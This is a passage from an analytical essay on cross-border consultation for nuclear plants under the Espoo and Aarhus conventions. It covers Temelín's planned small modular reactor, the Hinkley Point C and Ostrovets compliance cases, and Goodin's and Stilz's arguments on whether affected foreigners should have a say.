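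The Court still let national judges keep an unlawful extension in force temporarily if closure would create a genuine and serious threat of power cuts that nothing else could prevent. It also allowed a state to carry out the missing assessment while the project was under way, provided that the assessment covered the project's effects since the start. Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled the law in March 2020 but preserved its effects until the end of 2022. The cross-border assessment began in 2021, more than halfway through the ten-year extension, and both reactors kept operating until 2025.

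The parties to the Espoo Convention adopted guidance on extending the life of nuclear plants in December 2020, after several years of preparation. The Council of the EU described it as the most sensitive item at the meeting. The guidance is not binding and does not treat every extension as a new project. States have to consider, case by case, whether running the plant longer is a major change, whether an authority must decide on it, and whether it is likely to cause significant harm abroad. Joint Project's *Non-Paper* (2023) argues for applying the guidance broadly, partly because the original design life is an essential assumption in the safety analysis behind a plant's licence. The European Commission's notice on how the EIA Directive applies to changes to nuclear plants gives examples of relevant works and discusses longer operation separately.

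These texts may soon matter at Temelín, where the Czech government supports running the existing reactors for up to 80 years. In Ekolist.cz's *Aktivisté chtějí, aby prodloužení provozu Temelína mělo nové posouzení EIA*, Czech environmental groups cite the Doel judgment and demand a new EIA with foreign participation. Edvard Sequens of Calla points to extensive technical changes, more spent fuel and the need for cooling water in a warmer climate. ČEZ's spokesman, Marek Sviták, replies that the plant's permits have no end date, so there is no new permit to issue and no new project to assess.

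ČEZ's argument has some legal basis, because the Convention applies only where an authority has a decision to make. In the Doel case, Belgium's parliament changed a closure date and the owner carried out major works, whereas the Czech Republic has no closure date to change. But Sviták also said that longer operation depends on investment in maintenance, renewal or modernisation, and large enough works could bring the case closer to Doel. If a court accepted ČEZ's view without qualification, a state that had issued a licence with no end date could avoid consulting its neighbours about another 20 years of operation.

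### The new reactor at Temelín

The additional reactor is plainly a new project, so no such doubt applies to it. ČEZ's reference design comes from Rolls-Royce SMR, a British company in which it owns about a fifth. "SMR" stands for small modular reactor, a type that manufacturers hope to build largely in factories and assemble on site. The Czech Green Party objects to the word "small" because the International Atomic Energy Agency normally reserves the term for reactors of up to 300 MW. At 470 MW, the new unit would be almost as powerful as one of the existing reactors at Dukovany.

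| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2024 to 10 January 2025 | Upper Austria displays the first project documents in German |
| July 2025 | Czech environment ministry concludes scoping |
| 12 October 2026 | ČEZ files the full EIA documents |
| 4 December 2026 | Deadline for comments from Austria |
| End of 2027 | ČEZ expects the result |
| Mid-2030s | ČEZ hopes to start the reactor |

The documents run to about 500 pages. The consultancy Amentum Clean Energy, which wrote them, concludes that the effects on health and the environment do not exceed an acceptable level and rules out significant effects across the border, according to ČT24's *Modulární reaktor nebude malý, zní připomínky*. ČT24 says the documents were published on 9 October, three days before the filing date that Centrum.cz gives.

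Czech residents had 30 days to comment. The mayor of Temelín complained that the period began around the local elections, before the village had a new council. Austrians have several weeks longer, and they send their comments through their provincial governments. *Gefährliches AKW-Experiment in Temelin* (2026), a statement from the Austrian campaign group atomstopp, advertises a website that prepares an email with the main objections and the right address for each province.

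Upper Austria's representative for anti-nuclear policy has compared the documents with 75 requirements from the scoping stage:

| Assessment by Upper Austria | Number of requirements |
|---|---|
| Fully met | 4 |
| Mostly met | 46 |
| Partly met | 22 |
| Not met | 3 |

The reviewer works for a government that opposes the reactor, so the finding that ČEZ fully or mostly met two-thirds of the requirements is quite favourable to the company. But the count gives every requirement equal weight, and two of the three unmet ones concern nuclear safety. Critics cited by the Austrian newspaper Heute say that ČEZ has not shown that a large release is practically eliminated, and has not adequately examined what a severe accident would do to Austria. For a neighbouring country, those gaps could outweigh the 50 requirements that ČEZ fully or mostly met.

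### Can anyone assess a reactor that nobody has chosen?

The main Austrian objection is that ČEZ has not committed to a reactor type. The Rolls-Royce unit is only a reference, and another supplier could still build the plant. No reactor of this design operates anywhere, and Britain has not yet approved it. Stefan Kaineder, the Green politician responsible for the environment in Upper Austria, says there must be no "blank cheque" for the project. He wants the Czech authorities to suspend the EIA until ČEZ has chosen a specific, licensed design.

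The technical argument for waiting is stronger than the slogan. In another presentation, Lorenz quotes an expert objection that the designers have not finished their safety report or their calculation of accident probabilities, and that without these nobody can fully assess the radiological effects on Austria. The Environment Agency Austria had commissioned an expert study for the scoping stage, *New Nuclear Source A SMR at the Temelín Site* (Tomic, Popa and Velicu, 2025), so the Austrian side was examining the project well before ČEZ filed its full assessment.

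SÚJB, the Czech nuclear regulator, says it gives the environment ministry an opinion on safety during the EIA but examines safety more broadly and in more detail later, when it decides whether to license the site. An EIA can assess land use, noise or lorry traffic without a complete safety analysis, and a village near Temelín has already asked which roads the building materials will use. Companies that have not chosen a supplier commonly assess an "envelope", which combines the least favourable value for each feature among the possible designs. The Czech ministry approved the EIA for new reactors at Dukovany in 2019, about five years before the government chose KHNP as the supplier.

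An envelope works well for the amount of water a plant takes from a river or the height of its cooling towers, but less well for severe accidents, because the likelihood and size of a release depend on how particular valves, pipes and cooling systems behave together. If a fifth of the caesium escaped, as flexRISK assumed for the existing Temelín reactors, a 470 MW unit would release roughly 24 petabecquerels, about 240 times Finland's limit for new plants. The designers may have good reasons to consider such a release practically impossible, but Austrian reviewers need to see them.

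SÚJB's answer also leaves Austria out of the site licensing procedure that follows, in which the regulator examines safety in depth, when better evidence is available. Only ČEZ will be a party to that procedure, and SÚJB does not publish the opinion it gives the ministry.

Kaineder's proposal has a drawback too. By the time a design has a licence, the company may have signed contracts and spent so much money that nobody will seriously reconsider the project. Early consultation keeps more options open, which is why the Convention requires it. A second, limited consultation once the safety analysis is ready would serve both aims better than suspending the EIA. Article 6(3) already provides for talks if new information about harm abroad emerges before construction and could have materially affected the decision. ČEZ could also publish more about the Rolls-Royce design now, since its stake in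 the company makes a change of supplier less likely than the word "reference" suggests.

### Water and other plans for the site

Upper Austria says that by about 2080 the site could have trouble getting enough cooling water for up to 11 months a year. The EIA modelled conditions for 2060 and 2080 and found the supply secure or acceptable in most cases, but less secure in the driest ones, particularly if all the planned reactors operate. ČEZ maintains that water will not prevent construction. Its cooling towers recirculate water, replacing only what evaporates, and new units could use hybrid or dry cooling.

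The Austrian side also wants one assessment of everything at Temelín. Besides the two existing reactors and the new smaller one, Czech plans include two more large reactors, and a possible site for a nuclear waste repository is less than 3 km away. Separate assessments could each find a modest effect without anyone examining what would happen if an earthquake damaged several facilities at once. ČEZ's water study did consider the facilities' combined demand, so at least one subject has already been assessed this way.

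The ministry must now obtain an independent expert report on the documents and hold a public hearing, according to E15's *Další posun v přípravě modulárního reaktoru v Temelíně*. It may also arrange a hearing abroad. Its final opinion can attach conditions to the project, and the Austrian comments could influence those conditions even if they do not stop the project.

### What have foreign comments changed?

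Consultation has so far had its clearest effect on the assessment. When the ministry finished scoping in 2025, it told ČEZ to address points from the Polish, German, Austrian and Slovak comments as well as the Czech ones. ČEZ therefore had to answer questions it might otherwise have left out, though Upper Austria considers some of the answers inadequate.

Another project at Temelín, ČEZ's plan to double the capacity of its spent fuel store, has already gone through the full procedure. The plan is described in *UVP Zwischenlager Temelín Erweiterung* (Umweltbundesamt 2025), the final statement from Austria's environment agency. Dalibor Strasky, an expert acting for Upper Austria, submitted comments in December 2024. The expert report for the Czech authorities, *Gutachten über die Auswirkungen des Vorhabens Zwischenlager für abgebrannten Kernbrennstoff*, has a section on the Austrian comments.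 Its German version was translated with DeepL. Upper Austria put the final decision on display in November 2025 (Land Oberösterreich 2025). It thus received both a reply and a decision, as the Convention requires.

Documented cases in which foreign comments changed the design of a nuclear plant are much harder to find. Even when a permit contains a condition that a neighbour requested, the request may not be the reason for it, because domestic critics and the regulator often raise the same point. For example, the Czech Greens and Upper Austria both object that the reactor type is not specified. The nearest precedent at Temelín is the list of 21 measures from the 2001 environmental assessment, but at that time Austria could still delay Czech entry to the EU.

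## What happens when a state fails to consult its neighbours?

A state that fails to consult its neighbours under the Espoo Convention risks a public finding that it broke the treaty, usually years after it gave permission to build. A committee prepares the finding, and the parties to the Convention decide whether to adopt it, but they cannot cancel a licence, stop construction or impose a fine. Britain kept building Hinkley Point C after such a finding, and Belarus started a plant near Lithuania's capital. But Britain involved other countries before it approved its next plant, Sizewell C.

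### How a complaint becomes a finding

The Convention's Implementation Committee has eight members from countries that the parties elect. A government can ask the Committee to examine its own conduct or another government's. The Committee can also open a case itself if it "becomes aware of possible non-compliance", in the words of a draft procedure that UNECE (2004) published. Under the draft, the government concerned has three months to reply, or longer if circumstances require, and the Committee can request further information.

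Individuals and environmental groups have no right to bring a case, but they can send the Committee information. This is their only option if their own government prefers not to complain about a neighbour. Under its operating rules, the Committee opens a case on such information only if the information creates a "profound suspicion of non-compliance".

If the Committee finds a breach, it can recommend that the state notify its neighbours, even belatedly, hold talks with them, change its laws or report on its progress. The parties have occasionally gone further, as in 2008, when they issued a formal caution to Ukraine over its canal in the Danube delta. A caution carries no penalty.

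The Committee's findings go to the Meeting of the Parties, which normally takes place every three years. The parties created the Committee by their own decision, and the Convention gives it no power to bind anyone. Its findings are therefore expert advice until the parties endorse them as their shared view of what the Convention requires. Endorsement gives a finding more authority, but the process is political because the parties try to decide by consensus, and they include the accused state and others that may want to do the same.

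### Britain's decision not to notify

British planning officials had to consider whether Hinkley Point C was likely to have significant effects on the environment of other European countries. They concluded that it was not, so Britain did not send its neighbours the notice that opens an Espoo consultation. The government granted planning permission in March 2013.

Friends of the Irish Environment, a campaign group, complained to the Committee that Britain had not consulted people in Ireland. Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a Green member of the German parliament, also complained. Energy Voice reported that the Irish coast is 150 miles (240 km) from the plant and that the Committee had written to the British government of a "profound suspicion of non-compliance". The phrase meant that the complaints had met the test for opening a case, but the article treated it as an accusation of suspicious behaviour.

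In 2016 the Committee found that Britain had broken its obligations. Phoblacht's *Britain's failure to consult Irish citizens on nuclear plant breached international law* (2016), an article in the newspaper of Ireland's Sinn Féin party, reports that the parties were expected to confirm the finding in Minsk the following June. The Committee reasoned that Britain could not exclude significant harm abroad from a severe accident at Hinkley Point C, so the countries at risk should have had a chance to say whether they wanted to take part. It did not say that the plant was unsafe or that an accident was probable.

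The recommendations were mild. Britain was to talk to the states that might be affected and agree with them whether notification was "useful at the current stage", according to the price-comparison site SimplySwitch, which quotes the text. In 2017 the Committee also said that Britain should consider refraining from further works at the site. The Consultation Institute's *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point*, a reprint of a Guardian report, overstates this in its headline. Britain could consider the suggestion and still continue the works, and the works did continue. Workers poured the first concrete for permanent structures that March.

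### How good was Britain's defence?

Britain's position had more legal support than the finding suggests. A severe accident at a new reactor is not "likely" in the ordinary sense of the word. An Taisce, Ireland's national trust, had argued in the English courts that the EU's rules on environmental assessment required Britain to consult the Irish public. It lost in the High Court in 2013 and in the Court of Appeal in 2014. The appeal judges accepted that an effect is "likely" if there is a real risk of it, but held that a severe accident at Hinkley Point C did not meet that test. They also allowed the minister to rely on the nuclear regulator to deal with safety questions still open when he gave planning permission.

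The European Commission had also given Britain some support. In a 2012 opinion on the plant's planned discharges, issued under Article 37 of the Euratom Treaty, it found that the plant was not liable to cause contamination that would matter for health in another member state. But as at Temelín, such an opinion covers only the accidents that the applicant's government describes.

The main difficulty for Britain was that the Committee had already rejected the literal reading of "likely" in the Danube canal case. The parties, including Britain, had adopted a compliance decision, IV/2, and UNECE lists the Committee's findings as an annex to it. The English judges were interpreting an EU directive and did not have to follow the Committee, but by 2013 Britain had been given notice of how the Convention's own experts read the word.

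Both readings of the word are defensible. The Committee's fits the purpose of the rule better, because the British reading lets the state that wants the reactor decide alone whether its neighbours may comment on the risk.

### A late invitation

In a letter to Germany on 28 July 2017, the UK government (2017) maintained that it had not breached the Convention in the initial planning process and noted that the parties had not endorsed the Committee's recommendations. It still recognised "the value of constructive engagement" and invited Germany to comment on the current environmental information about effects abroad.

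The UK government's *Hinkley Point C Espoo Transboundary Consultation* (2017), an annex meant for all the states that had asked for further talks, linked to the project's environmental documents and called the non-technical summary the most relevant. A summary for lay readers is a poor basis for checking how much radioactive material the applicant assumed would escape, though it may suit the public.

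The larger problem was that a German comment in 2017 would have come more than four years after Britain gave planning permission, and after it signed the contracts that guaranteed the plant's electricity price. The comment could have led to better information or monitoring, but it could not realistically have changed the site, the choice of reactor or the decision to build.

Construction continued. In November 2025 ONR, the British nuclear regulator, inspected the arrangements for testing the plant's control equipment as workers installed and commissioned the first cabinets. Delays and rising costs have affected the project far more than the Espoo finding has.

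### The German public's own complaint

Kotting-Uhl also complained under the Aarhus Convention on public participation that Britain had given people in Germany no opportunity to take part in the decision on Hinkley Point C. Any member of the public may complain to the treaty's compliance committee, and she did so as a private citizen, as the barristers' chambers Landmark Chambers noted when the committee agreed to hear the case (ACCC/C/2013/91).

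In findings adopted on 19 June 2017, the Aarhus committee concluded that Britain had not made sure that the people concerned in Germany had a reasonable chance to learn about the project and how they could take part. The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention* quotes a passage under which authorities must consider how severe an accident at a nuclear power station would be "even if the risk of an accident is very small". The British government replied that it had consulted the public extensively before giving permission and was confident that the plant would have no significant adverse effect on any other country.

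The two findings concern the same plant but different duties:

| | Espoo Convention | Aarhus Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who should have heard from Britain | Governments of states at risk | Members of the public concerned, including those in Germany |
| What Britain failed to do | Notify those governments before its decision | Tell people in Germany effectively how they could take part |
| How the case began | The Committee acted on information from campaigners | A private citizen complained directly |
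| If the parties cannot reach consensus | In 2017 they postponed the decision | Three-quarters of those voting can adopt it |

The right under the Aarhus Convention matters most when a government is indifferent, because people hold it regardless of their own government's interest in the project. Under the Espoo Convention, Germany could have received a notice, declined to take part and left its citizens without a procedure. In Ireland, for example, citizens had started the Espoo complaint, but when members of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, asked about the Aarhus findings in July 2017, the minister answered that Ireland was not a party to the proceedings and had no role in affirming the result (Oireachtas, 2017).

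The parties to the Aarhus Convention endorsed the finding that September. They recommended that Britain change its rules to require authorities to give notice in ways that also reach the public concerned abroad. The recommendation applied to future projects, so it did not reopen the permission for Hinkley Point C.

### Lithuania against Belarus

Lithuania's case against Belarus was very different, because a government brought it and pursued it for more than a decade. Belarus had chosen to build two Russian-designed VVER-1200 reactors at Ostrovets, 45 km from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. Lithuania objected most to the site, because an accident there might force it to evacuate its seat of government. Lithuania had run the Ignalina nuclear plant until 2009 and had planned a replacement, so it was not opposed to nuclear power in general, and Belarus could suspect it of trying to suppress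 a competitor.

In 2014 the parties to the Espoo Convention declared that Belarus had violated four of its articles. *Ostrovets in the focus of the Meeting of the Espoo Convention Parties*, from Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that this decision remained valid after the next meeting, in 2017, which added nothing to it. The parties to the Aarhus Convention also censured Belarus in September 2017, for the third time by Lithuania's count. In the ministry's *Meeting of Parties to Aarhus Convention recognizes that Belarus continues to violate*, Lithuania complained that both its own public and the public in Belarus had been shut out.

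The Espoo parties considered the site again in February 2019. *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP* (2019), published by the Belarusian opposition news site Charter97, reported their conclusion that Belarus had not given enough information about why it chose Ostrovets, although its assessment did refer to alternative locations. Belarus's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) objected that neither the Convention nor the Committee's rules define "sufficient" information, that the Committee had not explained what was missing, and that Belarus had no opportunity to comment officially on the claims.

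The first objection is partly fair. A state should be able to tell in advance how thoroughly it must compare sites, and the Convention requires only a description of reasonable alternatives "where appropriate". But the choice of site needed a full explanation more than any other part of the assessment, because only a different location could have spared Vilnius most of the risk while still allowing Belarus to have nuclear power.

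Besides relying on the Convention, Lithuania passed a law in 2017 to keep electricity from unsafe foreign nuclear plants out of its market. The law targeted the Ostrovets plant. Belarus connected the first reactor to its grid on 3 November 2020, and Lithuania stopped commercial imports of electricity from Belarus the same day.

The boycott of the plant's electricity reduced its possible export income but did not prevent its start. Belarus could use the electricity at home, where it replaced power from Russian gas. The boycott was also incomplete, because until May 2022 traders could sell electricity from Russia into the Baltic market through Latvia, and Lithuania suspected that some of it came from Belarus. The Baltic states shared a synchronised grid with Russia and Belarus until February 2025, so current continued to flow across the border even without commercial imports.

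Lithuania used a treaty complaint and an economic sanction to oppose Belarus's nuclear plant, and it had a much stronger case over notification and siting than most neighbours would. It still did not get the plant moved or stopped, and Belarus started its second reactor in 2023.

### Why the parties adopted nothing on compliance at Minsk

The 2017 meeting was held from 13 to 16 June in Minsk, the capital of one of the countries under criticism. The parties could not agree on the single draft decision, VII/2, which covered cases including Hinkley Point C, Ostrovets and Ukraine's extension of old reactors. In the Council of the EU's *Espoo Convention* (2017), the EU regrets that postponement was necessary to reach consensus.

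Bankwatch, a network of environmental groups, blamed the EU. It said that member states with nuclear power had pressed the EU not to endorse findings that would set strong precedents, and that the EU spent much of the meeting coordinating internally. Bankwatch was campaigning for the findings, but its explanation is plausible because several EU governments were planning to run old reactors for longer, and one draft decision tied the treatment of Belarus to questions that affected those plans.

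At the meeting, the parties did adopt a declaration on the role of environmental assessment in sustainable development and climate policy (summarised in IISD, 2017). The EU also proposed a working group to do preparatory work for guidance on extending the lives of nuclear plants. The parties adopted that guidance three years later.

| Meeting | Result for nuclear cases |
|---|---|
| Geneva, June 2014 | Finding that Belarus broke four articles over Ostrovets |
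| Minsk, June 2017 | No decision on compliance |
| Geneva, February 2019 (extra session) | Postponed cases considered; finding against Belarus on the choice of site |
| Vilnius, December 2020 | Finding against Belarus reaffirmed; guidance on life extensions adopted |
| Geneva, December 2023 | Further decisions on Ostrovets and on Belarusian law |
| Geneva, December 2026 | Draft finding against France on the agenda |

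The EU expected the extra session in 2019 to consider Britain's case, among others. By then Britain had offered other states a chance to comment, which was most of what the Committee had asked for.

Belarus was censured repeatedly because it had few allies on the issue and the case concerned a single new plant. In *Parties to the Espoo Convention reaffirmed that Belarus had failed to comply*, Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs hoped that the 2020 decision would help it press for safer operation, a more modest aim than stopping the plant, whose first reactor had been connected to the grid five weeks before the session. In 2023, Lithuania's Ministry of Environment considered the two decisions against Belarus the most important results of that year's meeting.

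### From Rivne to Tricastin

In 2010 Ukraine extended the operation of two Soviet-designed reactors at Rivne by 20 years without consulting its neighbours. A Ukrainian environmental group complained, and in 2014 the Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee found that the Convention applied to the extension. Ukraine later carried out a cross-border assessment of longer operation at Rivne, but kept the reactors running in the meantime.

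The Rivne case worried other governments because life extensions are much more common in Europe than new plants. The 2020 guidance left some room for argument by asking states to examine each extension separately. The test case is now Tricastin 1, a French reactor in the Rhône valley that dates from 1980. In June 2023 France's nuclear regulator decided to let it run beyond 40 years, and France held no transboundary assessment first. Greenpeace complained, and Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025) reports that the Committee found against France in November 2025.

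The German newspaper taz reports in *Französisches AKW Tricastin-1* that France asked the parties to reject the draft decision. France also sought support abroad, and on 24 November 2026, a week before the meeting, its diplomats explained its position on life extensions to Kazakhstan's environment ministry, according to lifenews.kz's *Казахстан и Франция обсудили применение Конвенции Эспо*.

French reactor permits have no fixed end date, but the operator must pass a safety review every ten years. France can therefore argue that the regulator completed a routine review and did not authorise a new project. The groups opposing the extension say that the reactor has a 40-year design life, so allowing it to run longer is a real decision about additional risk. *Espoo Convention under pressure* (nuclear-news, 2026), which reproduces a statement from three of these groups, says that 13 other French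 extensions also break the rules and that complaints are pending over Leibstadt in Switzerland and two Ukrainian plants.

The parties met in Geneva from 1 to 4 December 2026. *Казахстан участвует в выработке международных решений в сфере экологической оценки* (lifenews.kz, 2026) reports that delegates discussed compliance and draft decisions but gives no result for France.

### Did censure change what states do?

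Sizewell C is the best comparison for Hinkley Point C because EDF designed it as a near copy, with two large reactors of the same French type. The same British regulator oversees both plants. Sizewell is on the Suffolk coast, closer to Belgium and the Netherlands than Hinkley Point is. This time Britain notified other European states during the planning procedure, and Austria took part before the British government gave permission in July 2022.

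Austria therefore had the opportunity at Sizewell C that Germany received at Hinkley Point C only after the decision. The findings of 2016 and 2017 probably contributed to this change. Britain had defended its earlier practice at length and had then faced two international committees, and it could easily avoid a third case by notifying everyone at the start. Other motives, such as protecting an expensive project from lawsuits, could also explain the change, so the timing does not prove that censure caused it.

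The comparison also shows that earlier consultation may do little for safety. Britain approved the reactors at Hinkley Point without notifying its neighbours, and later approved essentially the same reactors at Sizewell. Copying the design was meant to save money and time, which left little room to change it in response to foreign comments. Austria was heard earlier in the Sizewell process, but the reactor did not visibly change.

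France similarly disputes the finding on Tricastin 1 but has started to involve its neighbours in reviews of other old reactors. It gave notice of the reviews of Tricastin 3 and 4, which Environment Agency Austria's *Tricastin 3&4 LTO* (2026) examines. In *France conducts EIA for lifetime extension of 900 MW reactor fleet* (2026), Joint Project counts six reactors that have gone through an assessment. It still objects that none of the documents considers alternatives to running the reactors, and it demands accident calculations based on the largest release that remains possible.

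A state may accept the practice but still contest the finding because a formal precedent would limit its freedom in later cases. Britain's recent conduct suggests the same concern. Solicitors Journal's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance* reports that, before the Aarhus parties met in November 2025, Britain indicated it would refuse to endorse findings against it on another matter, public consultation about draft environmental laws.

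Censure works poorly on a government that does not mind being isolated. In 2021 the parties to the Aarhus Convention decided to suspend Belarus's special rights and privileges unless it reversed the closure of Ecohome, an environmental group that had opposed the Ostrovets plant. Belarus left the convention in 2022, which removed one way for its own citizens, and Lithuanians, to complain about the plant.

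For Austria, the Tricastin case may matter more than Hinkley Point C did. ČEZ also argues that longer operation at Temelín needs no new assessment because its permits have no end date. If the parties endorse the finding against France, that argument would be harder to defend, and Austria would have a precedent to cite before the existing reactors reach 60 years. If they reject it, Austria would have to rely mainly on EU law and the Doel judgment. Courts can enforce these, but the Doel judgment concerned two reactors with closure dates set by law.

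## Should people abroad have a say in the decision?

The Espoo and Aarhus conventions let Austrians comment on a Czech reactor, but neither gives them a share in the decision. Some political theorists argue that they should have one because the decision affects them. Others reply that a state owes outsiders protection from harm but not a vote. The second view seems closer to the truth, provided that somebody other than the state can check how well it protects outsiders.

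### The argument from being affected

The all affected interests principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) traces this modern principle to a maxim of Roman law that what touches everyone needs everyone's approval.

The best-known defence of giving people abroad a say is Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A democracy needs a list of voters before it can hold a vote, so voters cannot have chosen the original list democratically. If democratic theory set no standard for who belongs on the list, even Rhodesia, where a white minority ruled, could count as a democracy. Most countries use nationality, usually based on shared territory or history. Goodin thinks this makes sense only insofar as people who live near each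 other affect each other's interests. If interests are the reason, they should determine who votes, even across a border.

It is hard to say who counts as affected. Suppose Czechs and Austrians had voted on whether to build Temelín, and only people affected by the result could take part. An Austrian farmer would qualify if the vote led to a reactor, but perhaps not if it didn't, so officials would need to know the result before they could decide who could vote. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. This version suits nuclear risk, where harm abroad is possible but unlikely. It also resembles the Espoo committee's view that a state must notify its neighbours unless it can exclude significant harm.

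However, somebody must also choose which questions come to a vote, and that choice could affect anyone. Goodin accepts that the ideal would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since that is impossible, he suggests that international law could require compensation for outsiders instead.

Goodin's later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), makes a more practical proposal. He would add a tier of government above the state, with power only over matters that cross borders, and give everyone one vote for their representatives. Equal votes are fair in such a body if it handles many subjects, because someone with little at stake in one will have more at stake in another. Goodin warns that this may not work for a body with a single task, such as a water board. An Austrian-Czech assembly on reactors would have the same problem. It might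 need to give more votes to people with more at stake, which would give people a reason to exaggerate their stake.

### The argument from being bound by the law

On the rival view, only people who must obey a state's laws should have a vote. The state can take their money or imprison them under those laws, so they have a special claim to help make the laws. Outsiders may gain or lose from a law, but they do not have to obey it.

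Goodin objects that giving a say only to the people a law binds leaves out others with a great deal at stake. A government's fishing quota binds only its own fishermen, but it also changes how many fish remain for everyone else. The rule may not even exclude foreigners, because many states claim the right to prosecute people anywhere in the world for piracy, terrorism or counterfeiting their currency. Taken literally, it would give the whole world a vote on those laws.

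Ben Saunders's *Defining the demos* (2012) argues that democracy is about people acting together, so the important question is what a group may do, whoever its members are. The group may run its own affairs but should not injure outsiders, who need a vote only if it cannot avoid injuring them. A reactor is a difficult case because it cannot run without some risk to its neighbours. Counting every small risk as an injury would prevent any country from running a chemical works or an airport near a border, but counting no risk until an accident happens would leave neighbours unable to object beforehand.

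In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), Anna Stilz distinguishes between considering people's interests and giving them a vote. She borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which four men propose to one woman. Her answer will affect all four deeply, but they have no right to vote on it. Similarly, Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016 but did not owe them a say in its admissions policy.

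These examples show that being affected by a decision is not enough to justify a say in it, but they do not settle the nuclear case. A rejected suitor loses only the chance of something he had no right to, while a reactor's neighbour could lose his land or his health. Stilz accepts that a self-governing people must not significantly harm others, but she doubts that giving those others a vote is the best protection. She imagines factories in Peru that pollute Bolivia. If 30 million Peruvians vote with 10 million Bolivians, and nearly all the Peruvians want to keep the jobs, the pollution will continue with democratic approval. An international commission where Bolivians could contest decisions might protect them better. Luxembourg would be in an even weaker position than Bolivia, with about 1% of the votes in a joint decision with France on the Cattenom plant.

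Stilz also thinks equal votes carry authority only within a group that its members accept as their own. She imagines the United States trying to annex its zone of occupied Germany after 1945 through a joint referendum, in which American voters would have outnumbered the Germans. Few people would think the result bound the Germans. Austrians would probably not feel bound either if Czech voters outvoted them on Temelín.

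### A farmer 60 km from Temelín

Goodin argues that people should decide together when their dealings are frequent, wide-ranging, deep and fairly certain. A dairy farmer 60 km from Temelín, near the land over which Upper Austria sued, would have a very deep connection with the plant, since after a severe accident he could lose a season's milk or the use of his land for decades. But that accident will probably never happen, and he may have few other dealings with the Czech state. By Goodin's measures, he would have a reasonable claim to a say in how Temelín guards against severe accidents, but not to a vote in Czech elections.

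Under the rival view, only people who must obey Czech law have a claim to a say. Someone living across the border has no claim, because the Czech Atomic Act does not require him to do anything, while a steelworker in Ostrava has one even though she lives nearly 300 km from the plant. She also has more to gain from the plant, since the state holds most of ČEZ's shares and can spend the dividends on public services.

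The farmer's exclusion is not straightforward, though, because the Czech decision changes his legal rights in Austria and so comes at least close to binding him. Since the European Court of Justice's 2009 ruling, Temelín's Czech permit has prevented him from seeking an injunction in Linz. A defender of the rival view could reply that EU law changed his rights, and that Austria agreed to EU law when it joined. That reply is weaker for him than for a Czech voter, because the Euratom Treaty was nearly 40 years old when Austria joined and Austria cannot amend it alone.

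### When a regulator decides

Unelected officials at SÚJB, the Czech nuclear regulator, license the Temelín plant. Democracies usually justify such bodies by delegation. Parliament sets the aims in law and lets specialists apply them, because most politicians cannot judge whether a weld or a relief valve is safe. Ministers facing an election may also be tempted to save money on safety, because an accident will probably not happen during their term. Voters keep some control because parliament can change the law and courts can check that officials follow it.

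The farmer has almost none of this control. He cannot vote in elections for the parliament that delegated the power. At most, he may be able to contest an environmental decision in a Czech court.

A regulator's independence can also make bargaining harder. Austria could offer Prime Minister Zeman progress towards EU membership in return for access to the safety reviews. But he could not properly have promised that the regulator, SÚJB, would refuse a licence, because a regulator that follows political orders is not independent. EU rules now rightly require that independence.

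Officials who do not need votes have less reason than a minister to favour their own citizens. An inspector who finds a faulty valve can order a repair without asking which side of the border a leak would reach. Foreigners may therefore be safer with an independent regulator than with an elected one, at least for faults that engineers can identify. Independence protects them less when the regulator weighs the cost of an improvement against its benefit, because national law sets the terms of that comparison.

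The political scientist Giandomenico Majone has proposed that national regulators work together in cross-border networks. In 2011, Wolf thought this unpromising for Temelín because Austria and the Czech Republic lacked mutual trust and a shared approach to regulation. EU peer reviews of nuclear safety have since become regular, and regulators now know much more about each other's work. But Austria has no power reactors to license, so its officials rarely have to decide when a reactor is safe enough to run.

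### Whose tolerance should count?

Interviewers questioned 26,470 people across the EU in September and October 2009 for Eurobarometer's *Europeans and Nuclear Safety* (2010). The Czech and Austrian answers were far apart:

| Opinion | Czechs | Austrians |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible to operate a nuclear plant safely | 74% | 33% |
| The risks of nuclear power outweigh its benefits | 39% | 65% |
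| Their own country's nuclear safety authority does enough | 74% | 42% |
| Companies that run nuclear plants can be trusted | 69% | 26% |
| Radioactive waste can be disposed of safely | 65% | 26% |
| Nuclear energy is more of a benefit than a risk to them and their family | 66% | 13% |

The survey shows how differently people in two neighbouring countries can judge the same technology. It took place before the Fukushima accident and included no questions about Temelín, so it cannot show what people in either country think of that plant today.

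One possible explanation is that Austrians know less about nuclear power. Across the EU, 51% of people who felt informed about nuclear safety thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 30% of those who did not feel informed. But people who feel informed do not necessarily know more, and people who already like nuclear power may read more about it. Support also does not always grow with familiarity. In Estonia, the share with no opinion on the balance of risk and benefit fell from 14% to 5% in three years, while the share who thought the risks were greater rose from 34% to 47%.

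Many Czechs apparently recognise a risk from nuclear plants and accept it. Although 74% thought safe operation possible, 45% considered their country's plants at least some risk to themselves and their families. Better information could narrow the gap between the two countries, but part of that gap reflects how much risk people will accept for a given benefit, and neither public is mistaken about that.

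A joint vote would not be neutral, because its result would depend on which countries took part and how the question was worded. With the two populations weighted by their size at the time, about 56% of people thought a plant could operate safely, but roughly 51% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, against 43% who thought the opposite. A Czech majority in favour of nuclear power would thus have become a narrow joint majority against it, mainly because of which country the organisers had added.

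Survey respondents also said where they would put a new nuclear plant if they could choose. The most popular answer was a neighbouring EU country among Czechs (39%) and a country outside the EU among Austrians (41%). The question was hypothetical, but the answers are a reason not to leave the protection of people abroad to the host country's voters, since even people who trust nuclear power may prefer that somebody else live next to it.

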